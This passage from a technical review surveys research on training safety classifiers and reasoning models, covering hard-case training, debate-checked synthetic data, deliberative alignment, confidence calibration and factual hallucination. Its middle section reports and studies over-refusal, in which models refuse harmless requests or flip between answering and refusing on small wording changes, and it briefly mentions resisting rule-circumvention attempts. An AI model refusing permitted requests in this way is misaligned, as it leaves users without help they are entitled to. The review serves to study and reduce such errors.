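The rule is good at removing obvious mistakes. If the model is 98 per cent sure of the correct label on an easy item and the assigned label is wrong, then $q = 0.02$ and the chance of keeping the item is 0.2 per cent. On a borderline item where the model is 60 per cent sure of the correct label, the chance is 69 per cent if the assigned label is right and 50 per cent if it is wrong. The rule therefore does little to remove wrong labels on borderline items, where they are most likely.

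The second round raised the safety score from 0.841 to 0.848, which is no more than the 0.007 expected from retraining alone, and the score on custom policies fell from 0.878 to 0.875. The researchers did not run a second round without the hard cases, so the extra training could also explain the gain. The model trained in both modes did about as well on safety without the hard cases. When the researchers used reinforcement learning on the hard cases instead, the average score fell by 1.1 per cent in their best run.

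Liu and colleagues used hard cases differently. They had GPT-4o write reasoning traces for about 127,500 examples, again showing it the correct labels, and trained Llama models of three sizes on them. They then sampled several outputs for each item and kept every item with at least one right and one wrong output. To find more varied cases, they also sampled from three models trained on different parts of the data.

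For each item, they took one right output and one wrong output, each with its trace, and trained the model to prefer the right one. The method is a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before this stage. If $y^+$ is the right output, $y^-$ the wrong one and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the frozen copy, the loss is

$$L = -\alpha \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

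The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The loss falls when the right output gains probability relative to the wrong one. The weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and is higher for items with more wrong outputs. But a good model's outputs will also differ from the label most often when the label is wrong, so this weighting can give more weight to the labelling errors that Sreedhar and colleagues tried to exclude.

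The ablation adds one part of the method at a time and gives these F1 scores, averaged over the tasks of detecting harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals.

| Training | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, one dataset | 74.3 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| Labels only, all four datasets | 74.7 | 72.7 | 67.5 |
| Traces, all four datasets | 81.0 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| Plus hard cases found by the same model | 81.5 | 82.2 | 83.6 |
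| Plus hard cases found by several models | 82.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |

When trained on the same four datasets, models that learn from reasoning traces score 6 to 16 points higher than models that learn only from labels, a far larger gain than Sreedhar and colleagues found. The largest gap largely reflects a weak baseline. The 8-billion-parameter label-only model scored 11 points lower after three datasets were added to its training data, mostly because its score for recognising refusals fell from 87.7 to 56.6. Compared with the label-only model trained on one dataset, the gain is 4.5 points, and part of that could come from the additional data.

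Training on hard cases added another 0.7 to 1.0 points at every model size. The consistency of the gain is some evidence of a real effect, but this stage also included more ordinary training on traces, which could explain part of it. A fair comparison is difficult because preference training needs a right and a wrong output for the same item, and models rarely get easy items wrong. The closest control would be another round of supervised training on randomly chosen items.

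CoLaGuard's results hint that training on hard cases matters little. Sai and colleagues say the GuardReasoner model in their comparison was trained only on reasoning traces, but its scores on individual tests are identical to those Liu and colleagues published for the full method, which also trains on hard cases. If those scores are from the full model, CoLaGuard matched it without training on hard cases.

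### Generating cases and checking their labels

*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) generates all its training data from a written policy and ten to thirty unlabelled examples. GPT-5-mini first lists dimensions along which cases can differ, then a range of values for each. For every new case, the program picks a dimension, a value and a label at random. GPT-5-mini then writes a borderline case that should have that label and gives reasons for the label.

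A debate then checks the label. One copy of the model, the advocate, always defends the intended label. Two other copies, the judges, read its arguments and can revise their verdicts over two rounds. If both judges accept the label, the case enters the training set. Otherwise, GPT-5-mini rewrites the case in response to their objections and resubmits it, up to a fixed number of times.

One policy requires a chatbot to give a set reply when a customer repeats or rephrases a message three times. One test case was meant not to count as repetition because changing a single word reverses the meaning. GPT-5-mini wrote a conversation for it in which a customer asks whether adding selections to a combined bet raises the payout, then whether adding them lowers it, then whether removing them lowers it. The judges disagreed, and in the second round they swapped sides. One objected that all three questions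 were about how the number of selections affects the payout.

In the rewritten case, the customer asks only two of these questions and then an unrelated one about cashing out. The label is now safe because there are no longer three similar questions, but the case is also easier. A check that accepts only cases on which the judges agree will tend to shift the data away from borderline cases.

Mazza and Levi trained small models on 1,000 examples for each of four policies. They used the labels but not the generated reasons, so the results show how well this kind of data works without reasoning traces. On tests labelled by people, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 48–60 per cent to 85–93 per cent. GPT-5-mini, prompted with the policy, scored 73–94 per cent on the same tests. The trained Qwen model was slightly worse than GPT-5-mini on two policies, equal on one and much better on the fourth,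 which was about recognising health advice.

Checking the labels by debate raised accuracy on human-labelled data from 58 to 85 per cent. Accuracy was 53 per cent when a single model criticised and revised its own cases. Random label errors alone would probably not make accuracy so low with unchecked cases. If 30 per cent of the labels for every kind of case were wrong at random, most would still be right, and a classifier with enough data could learn the correct line. The low accuracy suggests that the errors were systematic, perhaps because GPT-5-mini often overshot the line in the same way.

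Accuracy also rose with the number of values GPT-5-mini could choose from, quickly at first and then more slowly, so variety matters too. But Mazza and Levi did not train a model on easy synthetic cases. The untrained Qwen model was close to guessing on three of the four policies, and it might have learned most of what it needed from 1,000 easy cases. The experiment therefore supports using synthetic data that is checked and varied, but does not show that the cases have to be borderline.

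Developers often mix borderline cases with other data. Dobrovolskyi trained Qwen 3.5 27B to sort documents into seven security categories, such as credentials, medical records and safe documents. About 41 per cent of his 78,358 examples came from public sources, 51 per cent were ordinary synthetic documents written by GPT-4, and 8 per cent were hard cases, also written by GPT-4. Before he balanced the data, he had 6,400 hard cases, of which 3,000 were dangerous documents that looked harmless, 2,500 were harmless documents that looked dangerous, and 900 were mixed or partly redacted.

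Training raised the model's accuracy on a synthetic test from 86.3 to 95.0 per cent. The trained model identified 98 per cent of the safe documents as safe, while prompted commercial models from 2025 identified between 37 and 78 per cent. Training on harmless documents that look dangerous may well have reduced the trained model's false alarms, but Dobrovolskyi didn't train a version without them, and his test contains similar cases.

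Fine-tuning can also misplace the boundary between categories. On 100 medical transcripts from a source held out of training, the model classified every transcript correctly before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it classified 82 correctly and labeled the other 18 as personal information.

### Deciding whether to answer

A chatbot makes a similar decision when it chooses whether to answer a request or refuse it. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and a refusal that comes from mistaking an innocent question for a malicious one is a hallucinated decision in the same sense as a guardrail's false alarm. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes using trace fine-tuning to teach the o-series reasoning models to make this decision. OpenAI argued that earlier models had to answer borderline requests without time to think, and had to infer the safety rules from labelled examples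 instead of learning them directly.

The method starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without safety data. OpenAI adds the relevant safety rules to a request, and the model writes a reasoning trace that refers to them, followed by an answer or a refusal. A second model with access to the rules filters the results. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the examples that passed the filter, so the model has to apply the rules from memory. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards responses that follow the rules.

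These traces differ from the guardrail traces above because the model that writes them is given the rules but not the correct decision, so it has to work out whether the rules allow a request. The filter may still keep traces that reach the correct decision through poor reasoning.

OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other models of the time both at resisting attempts to get around its rules and at answering harmless XSTest prompts. Improving on both matters because a model can easily improve on one at the expense of the other. But o1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the traces. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) applies the same approach to open models, with a stronger model writing the traces for a weaker one. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses on the training prompts,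 so the choice of teacher affects the quality of the data before any filtering.

Later work found that reasoning over rules can still lead to over-refusal. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) argues that a model trained only on detailed rules can become too strict or brittle, and proposes training it on example cases as well. *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* (2026) addresses a related problem in reinforcement learning, where a model can start to invoke safety rules too often. Its method gives more weight to the types of action the model rarely takes and less to the common ones.

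Small changes in wording can change a reasoning model's decision to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, asked OpenAI's o3, which had learned to reason over safety rules, for technical details about igniting a fireworks compound from a distance. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but cited the rules on weapons and refused when they asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words. The answer would have been equally dangerous either way, so these requests differ from a minimal pair, in which a small edit changes the right decision.

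Yuan and colleagues blame the choice between answering and refusing, which makes the model guess the user's intent. Like the missing costs in the experiments by Yamin and colleagues, the intent is often simply not in the prompt. They therefore trained the model to choose among a direct answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward for a response is its helpfulness $h$ multiplied by its safety $s$, each between 0 and 1:

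$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose a detailed answer to the fireworks question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a general answer scores 0.6 and 1, and a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1. The rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the general answer without having to work out what the user wants.

In a controlled experiment, researchers trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one with the new method, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method made responses safer when the intent was unclear, and about equally safe otherwise. Safe responses also became more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives flat refusals the lowest score and rewards useful alternatives. Both models learned from reasoning traces, so the experiment tests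 the effect of teaching different decisions, not the effect of reasoning.

### Borderline cases or traces?

Separating the effect of borderline cases from that of traces would require training four versions of one model, on ordinary or borderline examples, with or without traces. None of these studies includes all four. Sreedhar and colleagues and Liu and colleagues compare training on labels alone with training on traces, using ordinary data, but they add hard cases only to models that have already learned from traces. Mazza and Levi train on borderline cases with labels alone, and have no model trained on ordinary examples or traces for comparison.

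The most useful missing comparison is with a model trained only on labels and then trained again on hard cases. These should be the same cases used for the trace-trained models, since the two kinds of model may find different items hard. If the label-only model gained as much from the second round, developers could get that benefit without training a model to reason. If it gained less, traces might be helping the model learn why a borderline case gets its label.

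## How confident a decision is after reasoning

A guardrail could pass borderline messages to a person, but only if its confidence drops on them. Yaldiz and colleagues studied this, measuring confidence as the probability of the decision token. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA or 500 messages from OpenAI's moderation set. They tested each model on other items from the same source and on a related test it had not trained on, which was OpenBookQA (four-option science questions) for the question-answering models and XSTest for the moderation models.

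One version of each model learned from labels alone. Another learned through RLVR, writing a trace before each decision. The table gives ECE in percentage points for the three model sizes, smallest first:

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Label-only fine-tuning | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 29.9, 21.0, 16.8 | 7.4, 8.8, 6.0 | 24.4, 17.0, 14.8 |
| OpenBookQA (new to the model) | 19.0, 10.7, 7.2 | 4.6, 4.8, 4.3 | 11.5, 6.7, 4.9 |
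| OpenAI moderation | 16.2, 24.3, 17.3 | 3.5, 5.3, 3.9 | 12.2, 11.0, 10.7 |
| XSTest (new to the model) | 23.0, 18.2, 15.5 | 11.9, 8.3, 6.8 | 20.2, 12.2, 13.5 |

RLVR gave higher accuracy than label-only fine-tuning, by about 3 points on average, but label-only fine-tuning gave lower ECE in all 12 comparisons. The paper calls label-only fine-tuning "supervised fine-tuning", which could mislead readers because the training examples contained no traces. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether fine-tuning on traces gives good calibration. The researchers also used test-set results to choose which checkpoint of each model to report, which probably makes all the fine-tuned models look somewhat better than they are.

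RLVR lowered ECE, but mostly because more of the model's decisions were right. On CommonsenseQA, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 67.5 to 73.7 per cent. Nearly all its confidence values were close to 1, so its average confidence was roughly its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 97 per cent before training and 98 per cent after. The label-only model's average confidence was at most 76 per cent.

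### Why the last token is nearly certain

To find out why RLVR left confidence so high, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per training question from the models before fine-tuning. Depending on the model and dataset, between 94.6 and 99.9 per cent of the outputs ended in a decision token with a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right. RLVR therefore had almost no outputs with moderate confidence to reinforce. The reward would not have favoured such outputs either, because a right decision receives a reward of 1 whether its token had a probability of 0.60 or 0.99.

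Yaldiz and colleagues then replaced a model's trace with one from another question in the same dataset that had ended in a different label, and asked for the decision again. Between 92 and 100 per cent of decisions changed to the new trace's label, and the model still gave its decisions a probability close to 1. The researchers conclude that the decision token is an "extraction step", in which the model copies the trace's conclusion. On this account, the token's probability reflects how clearly the trace points to a label, not how likely that label is to be right.

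The models followed swapped traces about a different question, which is good evidence of copying. But a trace that ends with "so the answer is C" makes copying very easy, and the researchers didn't try removing that sentence. Doing so would have shown whether the models follow the argument or only its last line.

Other evidence suggests that the decision is often settled long before the reasoning ends. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cut traces short at several points and had four reasoning models continue from there. Once a model had written 20 per cent of a trace, its continuations varied little in whether they ended in a refusal.

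If the final token is nearly certain after every trace, any remaining uncertainty must lie in which trace the model writes. That uncertainty doesn't show in the last token's probability in a single output, but it can show up as different decisions across several outputs.

### Changing the loss on the decision

Yaldiz and colleagues tried to put the uncertainty back into the decision token. Their RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples 32 outputs for each question and compares each output's reward with the group's average. It then makes every token in the better outputs more likely and every token in the worse ones less likely. The repaired loss exempts the decision token from this process and gives it a cross-entropy loss of its own:

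$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{CE}}, \qquad L_{\text{CE}} = \begin{cases} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r) & \text{if } y \text{ is right} \\ -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_\theta(k \mid x, r) & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here $K$ is the number of options and $\lambda$ is 0.001. After a right decision, the loss pulls the token's probability towards 1. After a wrong one, it pulls every option's probability towards $1/K$. The researchers didn't want to push a wrong decision's probability below $1/K$, because the model might then argue for one label and output another.

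The repaired loss gave lower ECE than ordinary RLVR in all 12 comparisons, by up to 8.4 points. For the smallest model on CommonsenseQA, ECE fell from 24.4 to 16.0 while accuracy stayed at 73.7 per cent. Label-only fine-tuning still had lower ECE than the repaired loss in nine of the 12 comparisons.

Part of the remaining overconfidence is built into the loss. Suppose that a certain kind of trace leads to the right label a fraction $a$ of the time. The average target for the decision token is then

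$$a \cdot 1 + (1-a)\cdot\frac{1}{K} = a + \frac{1-a}{K}$$

With $a = 0.7$, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.85 for two labels, which is 15 points too high, and at 0.76 for five labels. Using the correct label as the target after a wrong decision would remove this bias, but it could create the mismatch between trace and decision that the researchers wanted to avoid.

Isotonic regression is a simpler fix that may work about as well. It uses labelled examples to estimate how often decisions at each level of confidence are right, then adjusts later confidence values to match. On the two moderation tests, applying it to ordinary RLVR models gave lower ECE than the repaired loss alone in five of six comparisons. Using both gave the lowest ECE in five of six. However, a lower ECE alone doesn't show that the adjusted confidence would help anyone find the doubtful messages.

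### One message, three confidence values

Suppose the bank receives the message, "I don't recognise this £40 charge, but my son sometimes uses my card." The correct label is "dispute". A model generates ten traces, six ending in "dispute" and four in "fraud". In one of the four, the decision token "fraud" has a probability of 0.99, and when prompted for its confidence, the model outputs 90 per cent. But only 40 per cent of its traces end in "fraud".

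If the bank sends every decision with confidence below 0.8 to a person, it will catch this error only by using the vote share as its measure of confidence. Voting would also change the decision to "dispute", with a confidence of 0.6. The stated 90 per cent is more text from the model, and its accuracy depends on what the model has learned about reporting confidence.

Vote shares can also be too low. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and found that base models were underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned first. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples gave it. If 25 samples give the right number and the other 25 give scattered wrong ones, the most common answer is right, but its confidence is only 0.5.

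So reasoning can make a model look overconfident when its confidence is measured by the probability of its decision token, and underconfident when it is measured by vote share. The underconfidence should be milder when there are few labels, because the winner of a two-way vote always has at least half the samples. Many of the 18 tasks that Zhu and colleagues scored by vote share have few labels, which may be one reason their results differ from those on mathematics.

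Nakkiran and colleagues also explain why the training loss matters. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 on two-option questions where that answer is right 60 per cent of the time. Its expected cross-entropy loss is

$$-0.6\log 0.7 - 0.4\log 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673, so cross-entropy training rewards the correction. Training that rewards preferred or correct outputs doesn't inherently reward it. Among three related Mistral models with 7 billion parameters, the base model and the supervised fine-tuned model were better calibrated than the one also trained with DPO. Those models answered in a sentence, though, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when supervised fine-tuning includes long reasoning traces.

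### Stated confidence and longer reasoning

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025 to state their confidence. The models often reported confidence above 85 per cent even when they were wrong. The researchers then varied how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, two of the four, reasoned before answering. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, more reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8 per cent and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5 per cent. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy barely improved and ECE rose. This is plausible, since reasoning can help a model work something out but can't supply a fact it never learned.

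The clearest sign of false confidence comes from questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence. Going from the lowest level of reasoning to the highest raised that confidence by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

Mei and colleagues gave a fresh copy of the model the question, trace and answer, and asked it to look for flaws before stating a new confidence. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA, but worsened it for Claude. A neutral request to reconsider, with no mention of flaws, slightly increased the average expected calibration error. All four models are now far behind the strongest ones, so the differences between them matter less than the finding that reconsidering an answer can raise a model's confidence as well as lower it.

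A more recent study argues that longer reasoning can cause overconfidence, but its numbers don't support that conclusion. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions with four levels of instruction, from answering directly to exploring several approaches. The last column below adds the reported gap to the accuracy:

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Average stated confidence |
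|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 49.3 | 95.4 |
| Light | 73.2 | 24.9 | 98.1 |
| Medium | 65.3 | 33.6 | 98.9 |
| Heavy | 73.9 | 24.5 | 98.4 |

The paper reports an ECE of 4.4 points without reasoning and 10.4 with light reasoning. These figures must be wrong, because ECE can never be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. Measured by that gap, overconfidence was highest without reasoning and fell by half with light reasoning. Confidence rose by about 3 points and then stayed near its ceiling. This pattern is tentative because only 42 per cent of the study's responses were usable, and a model may well be less likely to give a usable number when it is unsure.

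### Confidence along the trace

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes the trace-trained model missing from the comparison by Yaldiz and colleagues. The paper trains three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. The first learned from a larger model's traces that had reached the right answer, the second through RLVR, and the third through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own traces and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token.

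They measured confidence by how concentrated the model's predictions were at each token. If $V_k$ is the set of the $k$ most likely next tokens, the score is

$$c_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v \in V_k} \log p_\theta(v \mid x, r_{<t})$$

With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a score of about 2.3, and an even split gives 0.7. These scores aren't probabilities, so the researchers couldn't compute ECE from them. Instead, they tested whether higher scores were associated with success.

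Before any reasoning, they used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen solved problem has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsolved one. A useless score gives 0.5. After reasoning, they compared an ordinary majority vote with a vote among only the 10 per cent of traces with the highest average scores. The figures are averages over four mathematics tests:

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy: all traces vote | Accuracy: most confident 10% vote |
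|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 0.594 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Trace fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| RLVR | 0.320 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces gave the best results with ordinary voting, but the model's confidence scores were a poor guide to which finished answers to trust. The scores were more useful during reasoning. When Li and colleagues stopped low-scoring traces early, cutting token use to 30 per cent of the original, the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 18.8 to 26.9 per cent.

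The RLVR model's average scores helped identify right answers, even though Yaldiz and colleagues found almost no information in the final token after RLVR. The two results are compatible if a model's uncertainty shows up while it is working on a problem and disappears once it has written a conclusion. But the results come from different models and tasks, and two of the four mathematics tests have only 30 problems each. On one of those, filtering raised the RLVR model's accuracy from 29.3 to 40.7 per cent, a gain of three or four problems.

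Li and colleagues describe the RLVR model's confidence before reasoning as unreliable. Its AUROC of 0.320 is worse than chance, but the scores are still informative, because treating low scores as a sign of an easy problem would give an AUROC of 0.680, better than on-policy distillation. The AUROC was below 0.5 on all four tests, so the reversal may be a stable property of this model, but users would have to check the scores on labelled problems before knowing to reverse them.

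After on-policy distillation, correct traces had higher confidence scores than wrong ones early on, but this reversed later in the trace. Using only the part of each trace where the scores had been informative on one of the tests raised the RLVR model's best average to 63.5 per cent. For the other two models, no filtered vote beat the ordinary vote on average.

### Training a model to state its confidence

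Developers can also train for calibration directly. In confidence-supervised fine-tuning, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, sample ten answers to each training question and use the share that are right as the confidence label:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y^\star]$$

Here $y^\star$ is the correct answer. The model generates a trace and an answer, then a confidence score from 0 to 100. Training uses a masked loss, with a weight of 1 on the score's tokens and 0 on those of the trace and answer. For the message about the £40 charge, the model would learn to output 60.

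After this training, Llama-3.2-3B's ECE on GSM8K fell from 0.207 to 0.057, and its accuracy rose from 68.7 to 71.3 per cent. Its ECE also fell on two tests it had not trained on, from 0.473 to 0.178 on harder mathematics and from 0.225 to 0.065 on school science. The share of its outputs that contained a self-check rose from under 1.5 per cent to about 20 per cent, although no training example rewarded checking. In most of the outputs with a self-check, the model went on to state low confidence.

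Some of the drop in ECE probably came from the model learning to state lower confidence in general. When Jang and colleagues trained with random confidence labels, ECE was only about 0.05 higher than with the real ones, so random labels produced roughly two thirds of the improvement. AUROC rose from 0.51, close to chance, to 0.81, which is better evidence that the real labels taught the model something about individual answers.

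When the model had to state its confidence before reasoning, its accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. An extra loss that kept its reasoning traces and answers close to the original model's reduced the drop but didn't prevent it.

The label also has an odd consequence. The target is 60 for every answer to the £40 message, including the answer "fraud", which is wrong. It describes how well the model does on the question, but the model states it after committing to one answer. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, separate the two by asking for one confidence before reasoning and another after the answer. The reward for each output is

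$$R = c + f + \left[1 - (p_{\text{pre}} - \hat{p}(x))^2\right] + \left[1 - (p_{\text{post}} - c)^2\right]$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $f$ is 1 if the output has the required format, and $\hat{p}(x)$ is the share of right answers among the model's samples. In the £40 case, the target before reasoning is 0.6. After reasoning, it is 1 for an output that ends in "dispute" and 0 for one that ends in "fraud".

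The squared terms reward a model for stating a confidence that matches its chance of being right. If an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.6 earns an average of 0.76 from the last term, while stating 0.9 earns 0.67. The separate reward for accuracy is still needed, because without it a model could score well by giving wrong answers with very low confidence.

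On a mathematics test, a 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.028 with CALIBER, 0.059 with the best single-confidence method and 0.211 with ordinary RLVR. The model's accuracy was 78.0 per cent with CALIBER and 78.9 per cent with RLVR. With a 30-billion-parameter model, CALIBER's ECE was 0.022, and one of the simpler methods reached 0.023. However, that method gave almost the same confidence to every answer, and its AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.80 for CALIBER. The researchers used this mathematics test to choose each method's checkpoint, so the results on other tests are more trustworthy. On those tests, CALIBER had the lowest ECE in five of six comparisons.

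It is less clear that each confidence needs its own target. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the smaller model's ECE on the mathematics test was slightly lower, at 0.024. This isn't so surprising. Before reasoning, the best prediction of whether one answer will be right is the model's success rate on that question, so training on either target moves the model toward the same number, though one target is noisier. After reasoning, the success rate is still calibrated on average, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. On the other three tests, however, the matched targets gave lower ECE for both models, sometimes by a wide margin.

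The two numbers also stayed close together on those other tests, where the smaller model raised its confidence after reasoning by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 when it was wrong. These adjustments go in the right direction, but the model had most of its final confidence before it began reasoning.

### Rewarding a confidence margin

The third method estimates confidence from the model's internal state instead of asking the model for a number. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, stop a trace at several points $b$ and have the model answer immediately, several times at each point. The share of right answers, $Y_b$, shows how promising the trace is so far. They train a probe, a small network that takes the model's internal state as input, to predict this share, and use its prediction,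 $C_b$, as the confidence.

The reward compares the points where at least half the answers are right, $B^+$, with the others, $B^-$:

$$R_{\text{margin}} = \frac{1}{|B^+|}\sum_{b \in B^+} C_b - \frac{1}{|B^-|}\sum_{b \in B^-} C_b, \qquad R = R_{\text{ans}} + \lambda R_{\text{margin}}$$

The answer reward $R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 or −1. Suppose a trace on the £40 message starts badly and improves, so that $Y_b$ is 0.25, 0.75 and 1 at three points, where the probe gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The margin is $(0.6 + 0.8)/2 - 0.4 = 0.3$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the margin adds 0.03 to the reward.

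The margin is a relative target, as Wang and colleagues present it, only when a trace has both promising and unpromising points. If every point is promising, the second term is zero and the reward rises with confidence. The margin also gives a higher reward for a confidence of 1 than for 0.75, even when 0.75 is accurate, so calibration has to come from the probe, which is trained separately with a cross-entropy loss. The margin reward presumably helps by making promising and unpromising states easier for the probe to separate.

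Across five mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.091, compared with 0.130 for the same model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and the same kind of probe. Accuracy was almost identical, at 61.8 and 62.1 per cent respectively. The model's ECE was 0.101 before either kind of training, so most of the difference arose because ordinary RLVR made calibration worse.

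The paper also reports much higher ECE for two rival methods, 0.189 and 0.232, but it measures one by stated confidence and the other by token probabilities, so the difference could come from the measure as much as from the training. A fairer test used the probe throughout and changed only the reward. On problems from a 2025 competition, ECE was 0.317 with a squared-error reward on the final answer, 0.171 with squared-error rewards along the trace, and 0.123 with the margin reward. Moving the reward from the final answer into the trace reduced ECE more than replacing squared error with a margin did.

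## Factual questions after training on another model's reasoning

Developers train most reasoning models on mathematics and code, but people ask them questions of every kind, including factual ones such as "Which musician founded the Red Hot Peppers?" Unlike a mathematics problem, a factual question does not contain everything needed to answer it, so a model that never learned the answer can only admit that or make one up. Early reports conflicted on how reasoning training affects factual answers. DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-R1 did better on factual questions after this training, while OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor o1.

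Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, looked for an explanation in how developers had trained each model. They compared 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on two sets of short questions, with no documents to consult. TriviaQA has 17,944 trivia questions. SimpleQA has 4,326 harder ones, which its makers selected against GPT-4's answers. Qwen3-32B, one of the 12 models, graded everything. The table gives accuracy before and after the arrow for the counterpart and the reasoning model:

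| Training | Reasoning model | Counterpart | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces only | Distilled Qwen2.5-14B | Base model | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Traces only | Distilled Qwen2.5-32B | Base model | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Traces only | Distilled Llama-3.1-8B | Base model | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Traces only | Distilled Llama-3.3-70B | Base model | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
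| Traces only | Qwen3-14B | Base model | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |
| Traces, then RLVR | DeepSeek-R1 | Chat model | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Traces, then RLVR | Qwen3-32B | Itself, reasoning off | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Traces, then RLVR | GLM-4-Z1-9B | Chat model | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| Traces, then RLVR | GLM-4-Z1-32B | Base model | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RLVR only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Base model | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
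| RLVR only | DeepMath-Zero | Base model | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| RLVR only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | Base model | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |

All five models trained only on a stronger model's traces lost accuracy, by 0.4 to 9.6 points averaged over the two tests. The four models fine-tuned on traces and then trained with reinforcement learning gained 0.6 to 4.7 points on each test. Reinforcement learning alone lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons. Yao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on traces alone teaches a model the form of reasoning but not how to use reasoning to search its memory.

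### Different baselines

The third column of the table weakens this conclusion. Yao and colleagues compared every distilled model with a base model, but they compared most of the models that gained accuracy with something other than a base model. Qwen3-32B, for example, was compared with itself with reasoning switched off, which measures the effect of reasoning while answering rather than the effect of training.

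*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this on-and-off comparison for five Qwen3 models on TriviaQA. Reasoning raised accuracy by 4.0 points in the 32-billion-parameter model, just as Yao and colleagues found. The gain was 3.7 points in Qwen3-14B, which had learned only from traces, and 4 to 7 points in three smaller distilled models. When the gains are measured against the same kind of baseline, the difference between the two training routes nearly disappears for Qwen3 on this test.

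The distilled Llama-3.1-8B's loss of 16 points on TriviaQA is too large to dismiss in this way, but it may not come from reasoning itself. The developers had trained these models mostly on formal subjects such as mathematics, and heavy training on one subject could weaken recall in others. Yao and colleagues tested one version of this idea, that models forget more when training changes their parameters more, and found no such pattern. Of the four models they measured, GLM-4-Z1-32B had changed the most and gained accuracy, while DeepMath-Zero had changed the least and lost 20 points on TriviaQA. The subject matter could still be responsible. Testing this would require training one base model on factual questions with traces and another on the same questions with bare answers. Yao and colleagues used models that others had already released, and name this lack of control as a limitation.

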